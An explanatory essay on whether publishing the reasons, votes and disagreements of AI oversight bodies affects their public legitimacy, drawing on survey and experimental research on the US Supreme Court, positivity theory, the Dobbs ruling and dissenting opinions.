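# Does transparency about AI oversight bodies build or erode public legitimacy?

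## Legitimacy, transparency and the bodies that check AI

AI oversight bodies check AI systems or the companies that develop them. Some are part of governments, some are part of AI companies, and some are outside organisations that audit a company's models. They hold much information that the public does not, such as test results, arguments among experts and records of their own mistakes. How much of it they publish may affect whether people accept their authority. Most of the evidence comes from courts and other public institutions, where political scientists have studied the same question for decades.

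Suppose a seven-member review panel at an AI company votes four to three that a new model is safe enough to release, and the company releases it. The three dissenters think the company spent too little time testing whether the model could help with cyberattacks. The panel could announce only that it cleared the model, or it could add the majority's reasons. It could also publish the vote and the three objections, or even a transcript of the meeting. Someone who learns of the split might think better of the panel because its members evidently argued the matter out, or worse of it because it cleared a model that nearly half of them considered unready.

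### Legitimacy, trust and warranted trust

Legitimacy is the public's belief that a body has the right to decide and that people should accept its decisions even when they dislike them. *Legitimacy Is for Losers*, a book chapter about the US Supreme Court, uses the psychologist Tom Tyler's definition, in which legitimacy is what makes people defer to an authority because they feel obliged to, rather than from fear of punishment or hope of reward.

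Disagreement matters to the definition of legitimacy. Andeweg (2014), in *Studying Political Legitimacy*, illustrates this with Socrates, whom an Athenian jury sentenced to death. Socrates disagreed with the sentence but refused an escape that a friend had arranged, because he thought the laws and government of Athens had a rightful claim on him. If he had agreed with the jurors, his obedience would be no evidence of legitimacy. Similarly, if an AI panel blocks a model that most people already feared, the panel's popularity the next day is mostly evidence that people liked the result.

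Trust is the expectation that a body is competent, honest and well-meaning. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for legitimacy, which Andeweg thinks is a mistake. Two questions about the police in the European Social Survey show why. One, on legitimacy, is how far you have a duty to follow police orders even when you don't understand or agree with the reasons. The other, on trust, is how often the police treat people with respect. A person can easily give a high answer to one and a low answer to the other. In Tyler's 1984 and 1985 surveys of people in Chicago, respondents' sense of obligation to obey correlated only weakly with their support for the authorities, although each contributed to compliance with the law.

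Legitimacy can also depend on the subject being regulated. Dutch smokers complied fairly well with a 2004 ban on smoking in public places, but when the government extended the ban to bars and restaurants in 2008, many small bars ignored it and some customers intimidated the inspectors. Andeweg interprets this as a sign that people think the state should stay out of some areas entirely. Similarly, the public might accept a government institute testing whether AI models can help make biological weapons, but reject the same institute's opinion on what a chatbot may say about politics.

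Neither legitimacy nor trust is good in itself if the oversight body is bad at its job. Warranted trust matches how reliable the body is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "well-calibrated trust" for much the same idea, applied to AI systems and the companies that build them. If an institute discovers that its tests have been missing dangerous behaviour and reports this, some loss of trust is warranted. So a finding that disclosure lowers trust does not show that disclosure is a mistake. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication alone can produce well-calibrated trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and the rest take expertise to interpret.

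### Diffuse and specific support

Survey research on legitimacy usually draws on a theory that the political scientist David Easton set out in a 1965 book and revised in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Easton distinguished specific support, which is approval of an institution's recent decisions or actions, from diffuse support, which is a lasting loyalty to the institution that does not depend on liking its latest decisions.

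Suppose a woman thinks the Supreme Court was badly wrong in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Her specific support for the Court is very low: she gives money to campaigns against the ruling and tells a pollster that the Court is doing a terrible job. But her diffuse support is high. When the pollster asks whether her state should ignore the ruling, she says no, because the justices had the right to decide the case and the way to change the law is to win elections.

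The two attitudes are loosely related. *Legitimacy Is for Losers* reports that Gibson, Caldeira and Baird (1998) found an average correlation of 0.33 between them for high courts around the world, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Enough disappointment can also wear away the loyalty. Writing soon after Watergate, Easton wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of individual presidents to distrust of all presidents, which would damage the office itself.

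### How researchers measure diffuse support

Gibson (2024), in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, measured diffuse support with three statements, which the survey organisation NORC put to about 1,000 American adults in February 2023. In slightly shortened form they were:

- If the Court started making many decisions that most people dislike, the country might do better to abolish it.
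- Justices "who consistently make unpopular decisions" should lose their seats.
- The Court should become less independent and listen much more to what the people want.

Respondents chose among five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Since every statement is hostile to the Court, disagreement counts as support. The index is the average of the three answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With evenly spaced answers, a person who strongly disagrees with the first statement (1), disagrees with the second (0.75) and agrees with the third (0.25) scores 0.67. The national average was 0.55. Gibson reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77 out of a maximum of 1, which means the answers are consistent enough to treat as signs of a single attitude.

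The statements deliberately leave out particular rulings and the justices' competence. Earlier researchers had asked whether people thought a court did its work impartially and competently, but Easton suspected that such questions measured specific support. The common poll question about "confidence" has a similar defect. Using a 2001 national survey, Gibson, Caldeira and Kenyatta Spence (2003), in *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court*, found that the answers mix short-term and long-term judgments of the Court. A fall in confidence after an embarrassing disclosure could therefore reflect either passing annoyance or a real loss of authority.

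On this measure, support for the US Supreme Court fell after the Dobbs ruling. Across three surveys in 2020 and early 2021, around 30 percent of respondents gave no supportive answer to any of the three statements. The figure was 45 percent in July 2022, just after the ruling, and still about 41 percent in February 2023. Gibson concludes that the loss had lasted, although each survey used a separate sample. The percentages also include people who picked "neither agree nor disagree" all three times, even though they score 0.5 on the index. This is a small complication for a famous court, but it could make indifference look like hostility in the case of an AI institute that many respondents have never heard of.

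Gibson also describes how a single event might affect diffuse support. People hear of a decision and judge it, and that judgment shapes their running opinion of how the institution performs, which is specific support. They may keep that opinion after forgetting the decision, and over time a bad enough opinion can weaken their underlying loyalty to the institution. If disclosures work the same way, one published disagreement at an AI body should mostly affect specific support, and an experiment that measures attitudes five minutes later would miss any effect that builds up over years.

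The wording of the statements is easy to adapt to an AI body, for example "If the AI institute kept reaching conclusions that most people disagree with, it would be better to close it down." The statement about independence is harder to carry over. Supreme Court justices have life tenure, so a respondent who wants them to be less independent wants to weaken an existing protection. A company's review panel already depends on the company, so a critic might want to abolish it because it is not independent enough. The index would count this critic as an opponent of independent oversight.

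Another difficulty is that most citizens never have to obey an AI oversight body. They can, however, accept or refuse to accept that its verdict settles the matter. A question closer to the police item would be: "Suppose the panel cleared a model that you thought was unsafe. Would you still accept that the decision was the panel's to make?"

### What a body can make public

"Transparency" covers several different acts. The seven-member panel could publish any of the following, and each could have its own effect on the public:

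- its existence and mandate, meaning who sits on it and what it may decide;
- its reasons for clearing the model;
- its deliberation, through minutes, a transcript or an open meeting;
- its internal disagreement, such as the four-to-three vote and the objections of the minority;
- its performance and failures, for instance how often a model that it cleared later caused harm.

Transparency in rationale means publishing the reasons for a decision afterwards, while transparency in process means letting outsiders see the deliberation itself. Both can reveal disagreement, but in different forms. A dissenting judge usually publishes a considered opinion alongside the judgment, whereas a transcript shows people interrupting each other, changing their minds and conceding points for the sake of agreement, so a finding about written dissents may not hold for transcripts.

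It also matters who reveals a disagreement or failure first. The body can report it before anyone else does (self-disclosure), or it can come out through a leak, a resignation, a journalist or an investigator (outside disclosure). If one of the three dissenters resigns and gives the vote to a newspaper, readers learn about the split and also that the panel kept quiet about it. Experiments often compare people who receive some information with people who receive none, but a panel with three unhappy members cannot count on silence, so it should compare self-disclosure with the risk of outside disclosure.

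Complete openness is rare. AI developers already withhold some details of how a model might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, because publishing them would help anyone trying to do so. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish summaries or redacted reports, and give the full text to company boards and executives and, in some cases, regulators. This seems sensible, but it means that the public can't check the withheld material and has to take it on trust.

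### Three kinds of AI oversight body

State institutes are parts of government that study and test advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its more than 100 technical staff evaluate risks to national security and public safety, work on safeguards and advise policymakers. It is a research organisation, not a regulator, so it cannot forbid a release and relies on developers' cooperation for early access to their models. According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed. The UK institute publishes research papers, blog posts and a report on trends in frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). One of its studies found that leading open-weight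 models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Company review boards are panels that an AI company sets up to examine its own models or safety decisions. Their members may be employees, directors or outside experts. The company pays for the board and writes its rules, so boards' powers vary from giving advice to delaying a launch. In September 2024, OpenAI said that its board's safety committee could hold back a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The company also largely decides what the board publishes, which is usually a description of the board's role and perhaps a statement that a review took place, with little about votes or objections. Brundage and colleagues point to a conflict of interest in all internal review, because the company that judges whether a model is safe also wants to sell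 it, and safety staff can come under pressure to sign off early.

Independent auditors are organisations outside the company that carry out model audits, meaning assessments of an AI model or of its developer's safety practices. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models, do work of this kind. Some auditors take payment from the company under examination, which gives them a reason to go easy on it, and Brundage and colleagues want the field to explore other arrangements urgently. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. An auditor's powers come mostly from its contract. When a developer grants access to non-public information, it can strongly influence the timing and scope of the assessment, and whether anyone publishes the results. The public typically sees a report by the auditor, or a few paragraphs in the developer's own system card,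 the document that describes a model's behaviour and risks. (Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that do such assessments, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, but their complaint about developers' control is hardly one that flatters the existing audits.)

Auditors might find two models safe in published reports that deserve quite different amounts of trust, because trust also depends on what the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do such an audit.

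### Rival predictions

According to one theory, openness should help because of procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a body reached a decision, whatever the outcome. If people can see that the panel heard both sides and gave its reasons, those who lost can still respect how it decided. According to positivity theory, a related claim about courts, contact with a court raises support for it by exposing people to the symbols of impartial law.

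The opposite prediction is that openness will disappoint people. They may imagine that experts measure a model's risk and report the answer, but a transcript would show the experts guessing, bargaining and deciding by a single vote.

Transparency may also have very little effect. Few people read minutes, and those who do might judge the panel by whether they like the result. *Legitimacy Is for Losers* describes an experiment by Simon and Scurich (2011) that partly fits this. Participants cared about a judge's reasoning only when they disliked the decision. If the same holds for the AI panel, its published reasons would matter mainly to people who wanted the model stopped.

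## The US Supreme Court: does knowing a court raise support for it?

People who know more about the US Supreme Court have usually supported it more. Political scientists have found the same pattern for high courts in many other countries and sum it up as "to know courts is to love them". This correlation doesn't prove that knowledge produces support, but if it did, public bodies would have a good reason to show people as much of their work as they can. In a 2023 survey of Americans, the correlation had almost disappeared.

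### Positivity theory

James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira, two American political scientists, set out positivity theory in a 2009 book, *Citizens, Courts, and Confirmations*. It explains the pattern in four steps:

1. Something makes a person pay attention to a court, such as a controversial ruling or a fight over a nominee.
2. While following the story, the person sees judges in robes on a raised bench, hears people call them "your honor", and sees a courthouse that looks like a temple.
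3. These symbols bring to mind the idea that judges, unlike ordinary politicians, decide by fair and impartial procedures.
4. The person becomes more loyal to the court, and so more willing to put up with a ruling that they dislike.

The theory also holds that people credit a court for rulings they like more than they blame it for rulings they dislike. Suppose, for illustration, that a welcome ruling adds three points to a person's support for the Court and an unwelcome one subtracts one point. If that person likes five of the next ten rulings and dislikes the other five, their support rises by ten points.

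*Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that settled the 2000 presidential election, seemed to bear this out. Half the country had reason to be furious with the Court. Yet when Gibson, Caldeira and Spence compared a survey from the height of the controversy with surveys from 1987 and 1995, they found no sign of a fall in the Court's legitimacy, according to Gibson and Caldeira (2011), in *Has Legal Realism Damaged the Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court?*

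But some kinds of attention do harm. When President George W. Bush nominated Samuel Alito to the Court, campaigners on both sides broadcast political advertisements. Gibson and Caldeira found that these advertisements, including the ones in Alito's favour, lowered support for the Court. They suspect that viewers came to see the Court as just another political institution. *The U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy*, a later article by Gibson, lists other events after which researchers have seen people's loyalty shift, including scandals involving the justices and leaks of draft opinions. So even in Gibson and Caldeira's own version of the theory, exposure helps only if people see the Court as a court.

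### The correlation and its possible causes

The main international evidence comes from *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts* (Gibson, Caldeira and Baird, 1998), which analysed public attitudes in eighteen countries. The best-informed people were the most likely to support their country's high court, whether or not they were satisfied with its recent decisions. The US Supreme Court was not exceptional, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had just as much support. Satisfaction and lasting loyalty were more closely linked for older courts, which the researchers explained by saying that an old court has probably pleased one group after another over time.

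In the United States the relationship is real but modest. Gibson, Lodge and Woodson, in a survey of native-born Americans, found a correlation of 0.19 between how often people read or heard news about the Court and their diffuse support for it. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in support that news exposure can account for statistically, which is less than 4 percent. Only 32 percent of the sample followed such news even "somewhat often". (Americans may still know more than their reputation suggests: Gibson and Caldeira (2009), in *Knowing the Supreme Court?*, argue that earlier researchers exaggerated the public's ignorance by using flawed measures.)

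People who know more about the Court could support it more even if knowledge itself has no effect. A retired teacher may support the Court because her education taught her to value independent judges, and the same education may have given her the habit of reading news about it. Someone with a strong interest in politics may both follow the Court and care about keeping institutions intact. Support could also lead to knowledge, since people who already trust the Court may enjoy reading about it more. A survey that questions each person once can't separate these possibilities, and Gibson, Caldeira and Baird acknowledged that their data were essentially of this kind.

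A comparison with Congress partly answers this objection. Gibson (2009), in *Does Knowing What's Under the Judicial Hood Threaten the Supreme Court's Legitimacy?*, cites research by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, who found that Americans with greater awareness of the Supreme Court supported it more, while those with greater awareness of Congress supported Congress less. If education or a general interest in politics made people loyal to institutions, Congress should benefit as well. The comparison doesn't rule out causes specific to courts, though. For example, people who revere the law might seek out news about judges and have no similar feeling about legislators.

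European evidence suggests that the link between awareness of courts and trust in them also depends on what the judges are like. *Public Trust in the European Legal Systems*, by Garoupa and Magalhães, combined 173 national surveys from 32 countries, with more than 300,000 respondents, and matched them with ratings of how independent and accountable each country's judges were. Greater awareness went with greater trust only where judges were both independent and accountable. The paper also cites studies from outside the United States and Western Europe that found no relationship between awareness and trust, or a negative one.

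This looks a lot like warranted trust, since informed people trust courts more only where the courts are good. But the measurements are rough. The surveys had no questions about how courts work, so Garoupa and Magalhães used years of education and hours of television news as stand-ins for awareness. Well-educated people may also care more about judicial independence, so they could react more strongly to bad courts without knowing more about them.

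### Experiments with robes and television

Experiments can avoid the problem of prior interest and education because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Gibson, Lodge and Woodson published such an experiment on judicial symbols in 2014.

They began by measuring each respondent's support for the Court. Respondents then picked the issue that mattered most to them from three options and gave their opinion on it: government monitoring of internet searches without a warrant, sales tax on online purchases, or automatic citizenship for children born in the United States to foreigners. Next, they saw a headline announcing that the Supreme Court had decided an important case on that issue. Some respondents, chosen at random, saw the headline surrounded by pictures of a gavel, the Court building and the nine justices in their robes, while the rest saw it surrounded by abstract shapes.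 Everyone then learned that the Court had ruled against their view.

The fictional rulings were unpopular. About three-quarters of respondents said they would support a constitutional amendment to overturn the decision, and about two-thirds wanted it challenged rather than accepted as final. On average, the symbols did not change people's willingness to accept the ruling.

The researchers had expected this from pilot studies and were more interested in whether the symbols affected some people differently from others. The table gives the predicted gap in acceptance between the Court's least and most supportive respondents, with both attitudes measured from 0 to 1.

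| How often the respondent follows news about the Court | With abstract shapes | With judicial symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Not very often, or less | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| At least somewhat often | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Among people who rarely follow the Court, the pictures strengthened the connection between supporting the Court and accepting its ruling, up to the level found among regular followers. Among regular followers, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance, presumably because they don't need symbols such as a robe to remind them what a court is.

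Among inattentive people, however, the effect of the symbols depended on support for the Court. The symbols increased acceptance of the ruling among those with high support and reduced it among those with low support. Gibson, Lodge and Woodson suggest that some people associate the law with repression rather than fairness, so a gavel reminds them why they dislike courts. They conclude that symbols activate existing attitudes rather than change them. In a population with little respect for judges, more judicial symbols could therefore reduce acceptance of rulings.

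This result is much weaker than positivity theory requires. Since the researchers measured support before anyone saw the pictures, the experiment can't show whether robes and temples make people more loyal over time, which is the part of the theory that would explain the correlation. The main finding also depends on a comparison between subgroups that only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. The researchers also report that the symbols stopped disappointment from turning into resistance, but they never asked anyone if they were disappointed. They inferred it from how warmly people felt towards the Court just before the ruling, assuming that its admirers had expected better.

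The other experiment, Grimmelikhuijsen and Klijn's *The Effects of Judicial Transparency on Public Trust* (2015), studied a Dutch television series about judges. It was a field experiment, meaning it took place in ordinary life rather than in a questionnaire. The series raised viewers' trust in judges. The effect was largest among people with moderate prior knowledge of the judiciary. It was smaller among people already inclined to trust, probably because their trust had little room to rise.

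The differences by knowledge level make sense if people need some background to follow what a judge is doing, but learn little from a programme about things they already know. They also mean that the people who gain most from openness may not be those who know least.

This experiment comes closer than any other evidence on courts to showing that seeing judges at work can increase trust in them, but it is less clear why. Grimmelikhuijsen and Klijn credit the symbols of impartiality, but a television series also contains faces, stories and explanations, any of which could have raised trust. They measured trust, not diffuse support, so a viewer might have come to think better of judges without feeling more bound by an unfavorable ruling. The series also showed judges doing their jobs, which is a favorable form of transparency. A series about miscarriages of justice would be just as transparent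 but might not raise trust.

### Why informed people can support judges who use their own values

It seems odd that knowing more about the Court would raise support for it. Anyone who follows it closely should notice that conservative justices tend to vote for conservative results and liberal justices for liberal ones, and that the nine often split bitterly over what the law is. Scholars call the view that judges' own values shape their decisions legal realism, and the opposite view, that judges merely apply the law to the facts, mechanical jurisprudence. It is easier to see why unelected judges with life tenure might have authority if they only apply the law than if they make policy.

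Some judges seem to think realism is dangerous to admit. At her confirmation hearings in 2009, Sonia Sotomayor described judging in largely mechanical terms, and legal scholars criticised her furiously for it. Gibson and Caldeira think she most likely chose this approach strategically with President Obama's advisers. If they are right, the people closest to the Court believed that candour about how it works would reduce support for it.

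The puzzle has two possible explanations. One is that knowledgeable people are not realists. Gregory Casey found in 1974 that the more people knew about law and courts, the more they believed in mechanical jurisprudence, so perhaps people who pay attention to the Court mostly absorb its official story. The other is that people can be realists and still support the Court.

Gibson and Caldeira argue for the alternative, using a nationally representative survey of Americans. They found that Americans do understand judging in realistic terms but still regard the Court as legitimate, because they believe the justices use their discretion in a principled and sincere way. Americans tend to see members of Congress, by contrast, as bargaining for their own advantage. On this account, a justice harms the Court if she votes for a result to help her party win an election, but not if she honestly thinks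 the Constitution requires that result, even if everyone knows that her values influenced her reading.

The distinction also makes sense of an experiment with college students by Vanessa Baird and Amy Gangl, which Gibson discusses. Students who believed that the justices had followed the law thought the decision fairer, as one would expect. But it made no difference to them whether the justices had bargained and compromised. Gibson's explanation is that bargaining can be an honest attempt to settle a disagreement, and that people only object when it is self-interested. (Baird and Gangl also tried to persuade some students that a decision was political, and failed with most of them, which gives some idea of how firmly people hold the legal picture of judging.)

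A survey can't establish that belief in the justices' sincerity produces support for the Court, since people who like the Court may think well of the justices' motives for that reason. *Beyond the myth of legality?* provides better evidence from two experiments in Norway and Portugal, which varied the description of the judges' motives separately from whether participants liked the result. Describing the judges as partisan made participants see the decision as less fair and accept it less. Describing them as pursuing policy goals lowered neither perceived fairness nor acceptance, compared with describing them as following the law.

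This is encouraging for any body whose experts have to use judgment. People seem able to learn that a decision involved discretion without losing respect for it. But they need to believe that the discretion was honest, and a body can't create that belief just by publishing more. If close observers conclude that the decision-makers are partisan, greater knowledge will lower public support.

### Is support really about ideology?

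Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston (2013) challenged the idea that loyalty to the Court depends little on its decisions. They argued that people use the Court's rulings to judge how liberal or conservative it is, and grant it less legitimacy if its ideology seems far from their own.

Johnston and a co-author gave an example in a 2012 article for the polling company YouGov. The Court had just upheld the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, although most of its rulings leaned to the right. Among people with little political knowledge who had heard about the ruling, Democrats were about 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to trust the Court to make the right decisions for the country, but among highly knowledgeable people, Democrats were 12 points less likely to trust it. A question about whether the Court "gets too mixed up in politics" produced the same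 reversal.

Johnston's explanation is that less informed people judged the Court by the one ruling they had heard of, while well-informed people knew that it usually sided with conservatives. If this is correct, people who learn about the Court not only see symbols such as robes but also learn which side it usually takes, which raises support in some people and lowers it in others.

Defenders of the older view reply that ideology matters much less than basic commitments such as belief in the rule of law. Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, attribute this position to Gibson and Michael Nelson, among others. In Gibson's comparison of surveys from 2020 and 2023, ideological disagreement with the Court was only weakly related to diffuse support in both years, while democratic values were strongly related to it. The YouGov questions also have a problem. Asking whether the Court can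 be "trusted to make decisions that are right for the country" seems to invite people to judge its decisions, so the answers will partly reflect specific support.

Democrats and Republicans also had very similar levels of diffuse support for most of the 2010s. This is evidence for the older view, but it isn't decisive, because party averages can be similar even if ideology matters a good deal to individuals. If uninformed Democrats like the Court more than uninformed Republicans do, and informed Democrats like it less than informed Republicans do, the differences will partly cancel out in the averages.

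Both sides could also be right about different periods. For decades the Court gave each party some important victories, so a person's ideology didn't reliably predict whether the Court would rule their way. Justices nominated by Republican presidents sometimes voted with the liberals, and justices nominated by Democratic presidents sometimes voted with the conservatives. Davis and Hitt compare the justices' voting records at twenty-year intervals and find such crossovers in 1964, 1984 and 2004, but none in 2024.

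### What happened after Dobbs

The 2022 Dobbs ruling on abortion severely tested the view that unpopular rulings do little lasting damage to support for the Court. Gibson, previously a leading defender of that view, found that support fell after the ruling and was still lower in February 2023. He described the harm as perhaps unprecedented.

A theory that Jeffery Mondak and Shannon Ishiyama Smithey proposed in 1997 gave some reason to expect a recovery. It holds that people who believe in the rule of law feel a need to support the institution that stands for it, so their loyalty grows back as the memory of a bad ruling fades. Gibson calls this "values-based regeneration". In his February 2023 survey, opinions of the Dobbs ruling predicted support for the Court much less well than in July 2022, and democratic values predicted it strongly. He thought this might be a sign of regeneration under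 way, but he couldn't be sure because the July 2022 survey had no questions about democratic values to compare with.

By the next survey, in October 2023, support had fallen to a new low, considerably below its level in the earlier surveys after Dobbs. Each survey questioned different people, which may explain some of the drop. Still, support had clearly not recovered sixteen months after the ruling.

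Gibson also compared what predicted support for the Court in 2020 and in October 2023. Satisfaction with the Court's policies was weakly connected to diffuse support before Dobbs and much more strongly connected afterwards, mainly because dissatisfied people withdrew their loyalty. Awareness of the Court, meanwhile, nearly stopped predicting support. Gibson suggests that the Dobbs controversy drew almost everyone's attention, which left little difference between the attentive and the inattentive. But it could equally be that people who paid attention were now learning something different about the Court. News coverage in 2023 still showed judicial symbols such as robes, but it also included many stories about six conservatives outvoting three liberals. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, though the second would be much more worrying for anyone who hopes that openness builds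 loyalty.

### The partisan split

The loss of support was very uneven. In *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?*, Matthew Levendusky and colleagues (2024) used eight rounds of interviews with the same panel and 18 national surveys from two decades. They found little partisan polarisation in earlier years, but in 2022 and 2023 Democrats and Republicans were clearly split in their favourability towards the Court, their trust in it, their view of its legitimacy, and their support for reforming it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Politicians in Robes*, Levendusky said that there was no real evidence of polarisation before Dobbs.

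Davis and Hitt date the split earlier. They combined surveys from 2012 to 2024 that all used the same six statements about the Court. The parties differed little up to July 2016. In the next survey, in September 2020, Democrats' support was 0.11 lower than Republicans' on a scale from 0 to 1. Democrats' support had dropped a further 0.13 by May 2022, when someone leaked a draft of the Dobbs opinion, and it fell another 0.07 by the June survey. It then recovered slightly but stayed well below its earlier level through the end of 2024.

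The disagreement about 2020 matters because a gap that existed then can't have started with Dobbs. Davis and Hitt have only one survey from that year, so they may have caught a temporary dip. But several events before Dobbs could plausibly have caused a gap. Senate Republicans refused to consider President Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland, in 2016. Over 20 million people watched the 2018 hearings at which Christine Blasey Ford accused Brett Kavanaugh of sexual assault and he denied it. In 2020 the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett shortly before an election, although Republicans had given an approaching election as their reason to block Garland. Davis and Hitt think that Democrats came to see themselves as permanent losers at the Court, and that Dobbs made this worse.

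The Kavanaugh hearings don't fit well with a simple version of positivity theory, in which attention to the Court normally raises support for it. On that view, an audience of 20 million should have been an opportunity to build support. But viewers saw a party fight over a seat, which is closer to the Alito advertisements than to a judge reading out a judgment.

Party loyalty doesn't explain everything either. Davis and Hitt interviewed the same people repeatedly between May 2022 and April 2024, and more than seven in ten of both Republicans and Democrats ended with lower support for the Court than they started with. Republicans had just won a victory on abortion that many had wanted for decades, so if people simply rewarded the Court for taking their side, Republicans' support should have risen. Davis and Hitt call the result curious and offer little explanation. Perhaps some Republicans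 liked the ruling but were uncomfortable with how political the Court had come to look. Many of the individual declines were small, though, so this finding supports only limited conclusions.

### Can a single ruling change people's loyalty?

Surveys before and after Dobbs can't separate the effect of the ruling from everything else that happened at the time. To see how a new decision affects people, Gibson included an experiment in the October 2023 survey, which had 1,194 respondents. He first asked about their attitudes to the Court and to abortion. He then asked some to imagine that the Court had legalised nearly all abortions nationwide, and others to imagine that it had outlawed nearly all of them. Finally, he repeated the questions about the Court.

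Diffuse support changed by only 0.01 on average among people who heard a ruling they were likely to approve of, and by 0.00 among those who heard one they were likely to dislike. But specific support, meaning satisfaction with the Court's policies and job performance, depended on which ruling people heard. People do not seem to have simply repeated the answers they had given a few minutes before, since their satisfaction would then have stayed the same too. *Devolving Dobbs*, a 2025 study of state high courts, also found that specific support changed in the context of abortion rulings while diffuse support did not.

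So a single decision, even on abortion, seems to have little immediate effect on loyalty. The effect of a long run of decisions is harder to infer. Davis and Hitt object to treating such results as evidence that the two kinds of support are independent, because Easton expected discontent to wear down loyalty only if it lasted long enough, which an experiment of a few minutes can't show. Gibson makes a similar point about his own experiment, and adds that by late 2023 people may already have taken the Court's position on abortion into account, so they learned nothing new from one more ruling on it.

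These findings fit together reasonably well if loyalty to the Court changes gradually. One unpopular ruling barely reduces it, so a researcher who measures it before and after a single ruling will find almost no change. But if people dislike more rulings than they like for years, their loyalty will eventually run out. Dobbs may have made many Democrats notice a loss of loyalty that earlier rulings had partly caused.

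### How much of positivity theory is left

The best-supported part of the theory is that people can dislike a decision without turning against the institution. *Bush v. Gore* is one example, and Gibson's abortion experiment is another, although the Court had already lost much of its support by the time of the experiment. Judicial symbols also seem to help some people connect their general respect for the Court to a particular ruling, but only if they already have that respect. An AI institute would have fewer such symbols to remind people of any respect they had for it.

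The evidence for an asymmetry between credit and blame is weaker. Gibson tested for it in his abortion experiment and found no clear sign that people reacted more strongly to welcome rulings than to unwelcome ones. Even if the asymmetry exists, it only protects a court that gives everyone a reasonable number of victories. If a man's support rises three points after a ruling he likes and falls one point after a ruling he dislikes, it will fall six points over ten rulings if he dislikes nine of them. Gibson, Caldeira and Baird suggested in 1998 that old courts build loyalty by pleasing different groups in turn, but by the 2020s the Supreme Court had largely stopped pleasing Democrats.

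The claim that knowing a court generally raises support for it does not hold. It may have been true of the Supreme Court in the 1990s, when an attentive citizen would have seen a court whose votes did not follow party lines very closely. The European surveys already suggested that the claim fails where judges lack independence or accountability, and the American surveys after Dobbs suggest that it can also stop being true of a court where it once held.

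More Americans would probably want to reform the Court if they were better informed about it. *A decade-long longitudinal survey...* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2022) compared the Court's positions on policy questions with the public's. It found that many Americans underestimated how conservative the Court had become, and that this made them less likely to support changing it.

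## Published disagreement: dissenting judges and central bankers

People who followed the US Supreme Court after the Dobbs ruling learned that its nine justices often split six to three. Some European constitutional courts, by contrast, have banned the publication of dissenting opinions, partly to protect their standing with the public. Norway's Supreme Court has published its judges' individual opinions since 1863, but before that it resisted doing so for over four decades because it feared for its reputation (Bentsen 2019, *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions*).

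Political scientists have tested whether this fear is justified, mostly by describing invented rulings to people and varying how the judges voted. Economists have used US Federal Reserve records to study a different risk, that committee members stop speaking frankly once they know the public will read what they say.

### Two predictions

Judges who have written about dissent mostly expected it to do harm. Chief Justice Earl Warren worked hard for a unanimous ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools, because he thought a split would encourage resistance. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1958 that "disunity cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which judges' authority depends. If even the best-qualified people can't agree on the answer, he reasoned, others will feel free to ignore it when they think they won't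 get caught. *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (Salamone, 2014) collects several such warnings, including two from judges who were dissenting when they gave them, Edward White in 1895 and Stephen Breyer in *Bush v. Gore*. Breyer wrote that a split decision "runs the risk of undermining the public's confidence in the Court".

The worry is that dissent makes law look like politics. If five judges read a statute one way and four another, the result seems to depend on who happens to sit on the bench.

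Research on procedural justice leads to the opposite prediction. Suppose a court rules, by five votes to four, that employers may read messages on employees' work phones. An employee who hates the ruling can at least see that four judges took her side and infer that the court heard her argument. On this view, dissent should matter most to people who dislike the ruling, since those who like it have little reason to ask how the court reached it.

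Either effect could depend on the issue. People with firm opinions about abortion probably won't change their minds about an abortion ruling because of the vote count, but they may defer to nine judges who all agree on a question of contract law they care little about.

### The American experiments

The earliest evidence was thin. In 1987 Thomas Marshall compared opinion polls from before and after 18 Supreme Court rulings and found that unanimity made no significant difference, but only two of the rulings were unanimous.

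In *Why do people accept public policies they oppose*, Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005) reported the first experiment, on a national sample of Americans. They asked people whether officials should keep or destroy the disputed Florida ballots from the 2000 presidential election, and then described a decision that went against each person's preference. Some read that the judges had been nearly unanimous and others that they had split along party lines. The split did not significantly affect whether people would go along with the decision.

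This result counts against the view that dissent damages courts, since a party-line split is the most political kind of dissent. But it may reflect the Florida dispute more than the effect of dissent. Critics objected that respondents' feelings about the real election could have outweighed anything in the description. Respondents had also recently watched the Supreme Court settle that election by five votes to four, so they could hardly have learned much more about how judges behave from an invented vote.

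James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott (2009), in *Courting the Public*, therefore chose less controversial material. They gave political science students at the University of California, Davis, mock newspaper articles about rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy. The articles varied in whether the Court was unanimous or divided, whether the result was liberal or conservative, and whether the Court followed or overturned precedent. Unanimity increased both agreement with the rulings and acceptance of them on all three issues.

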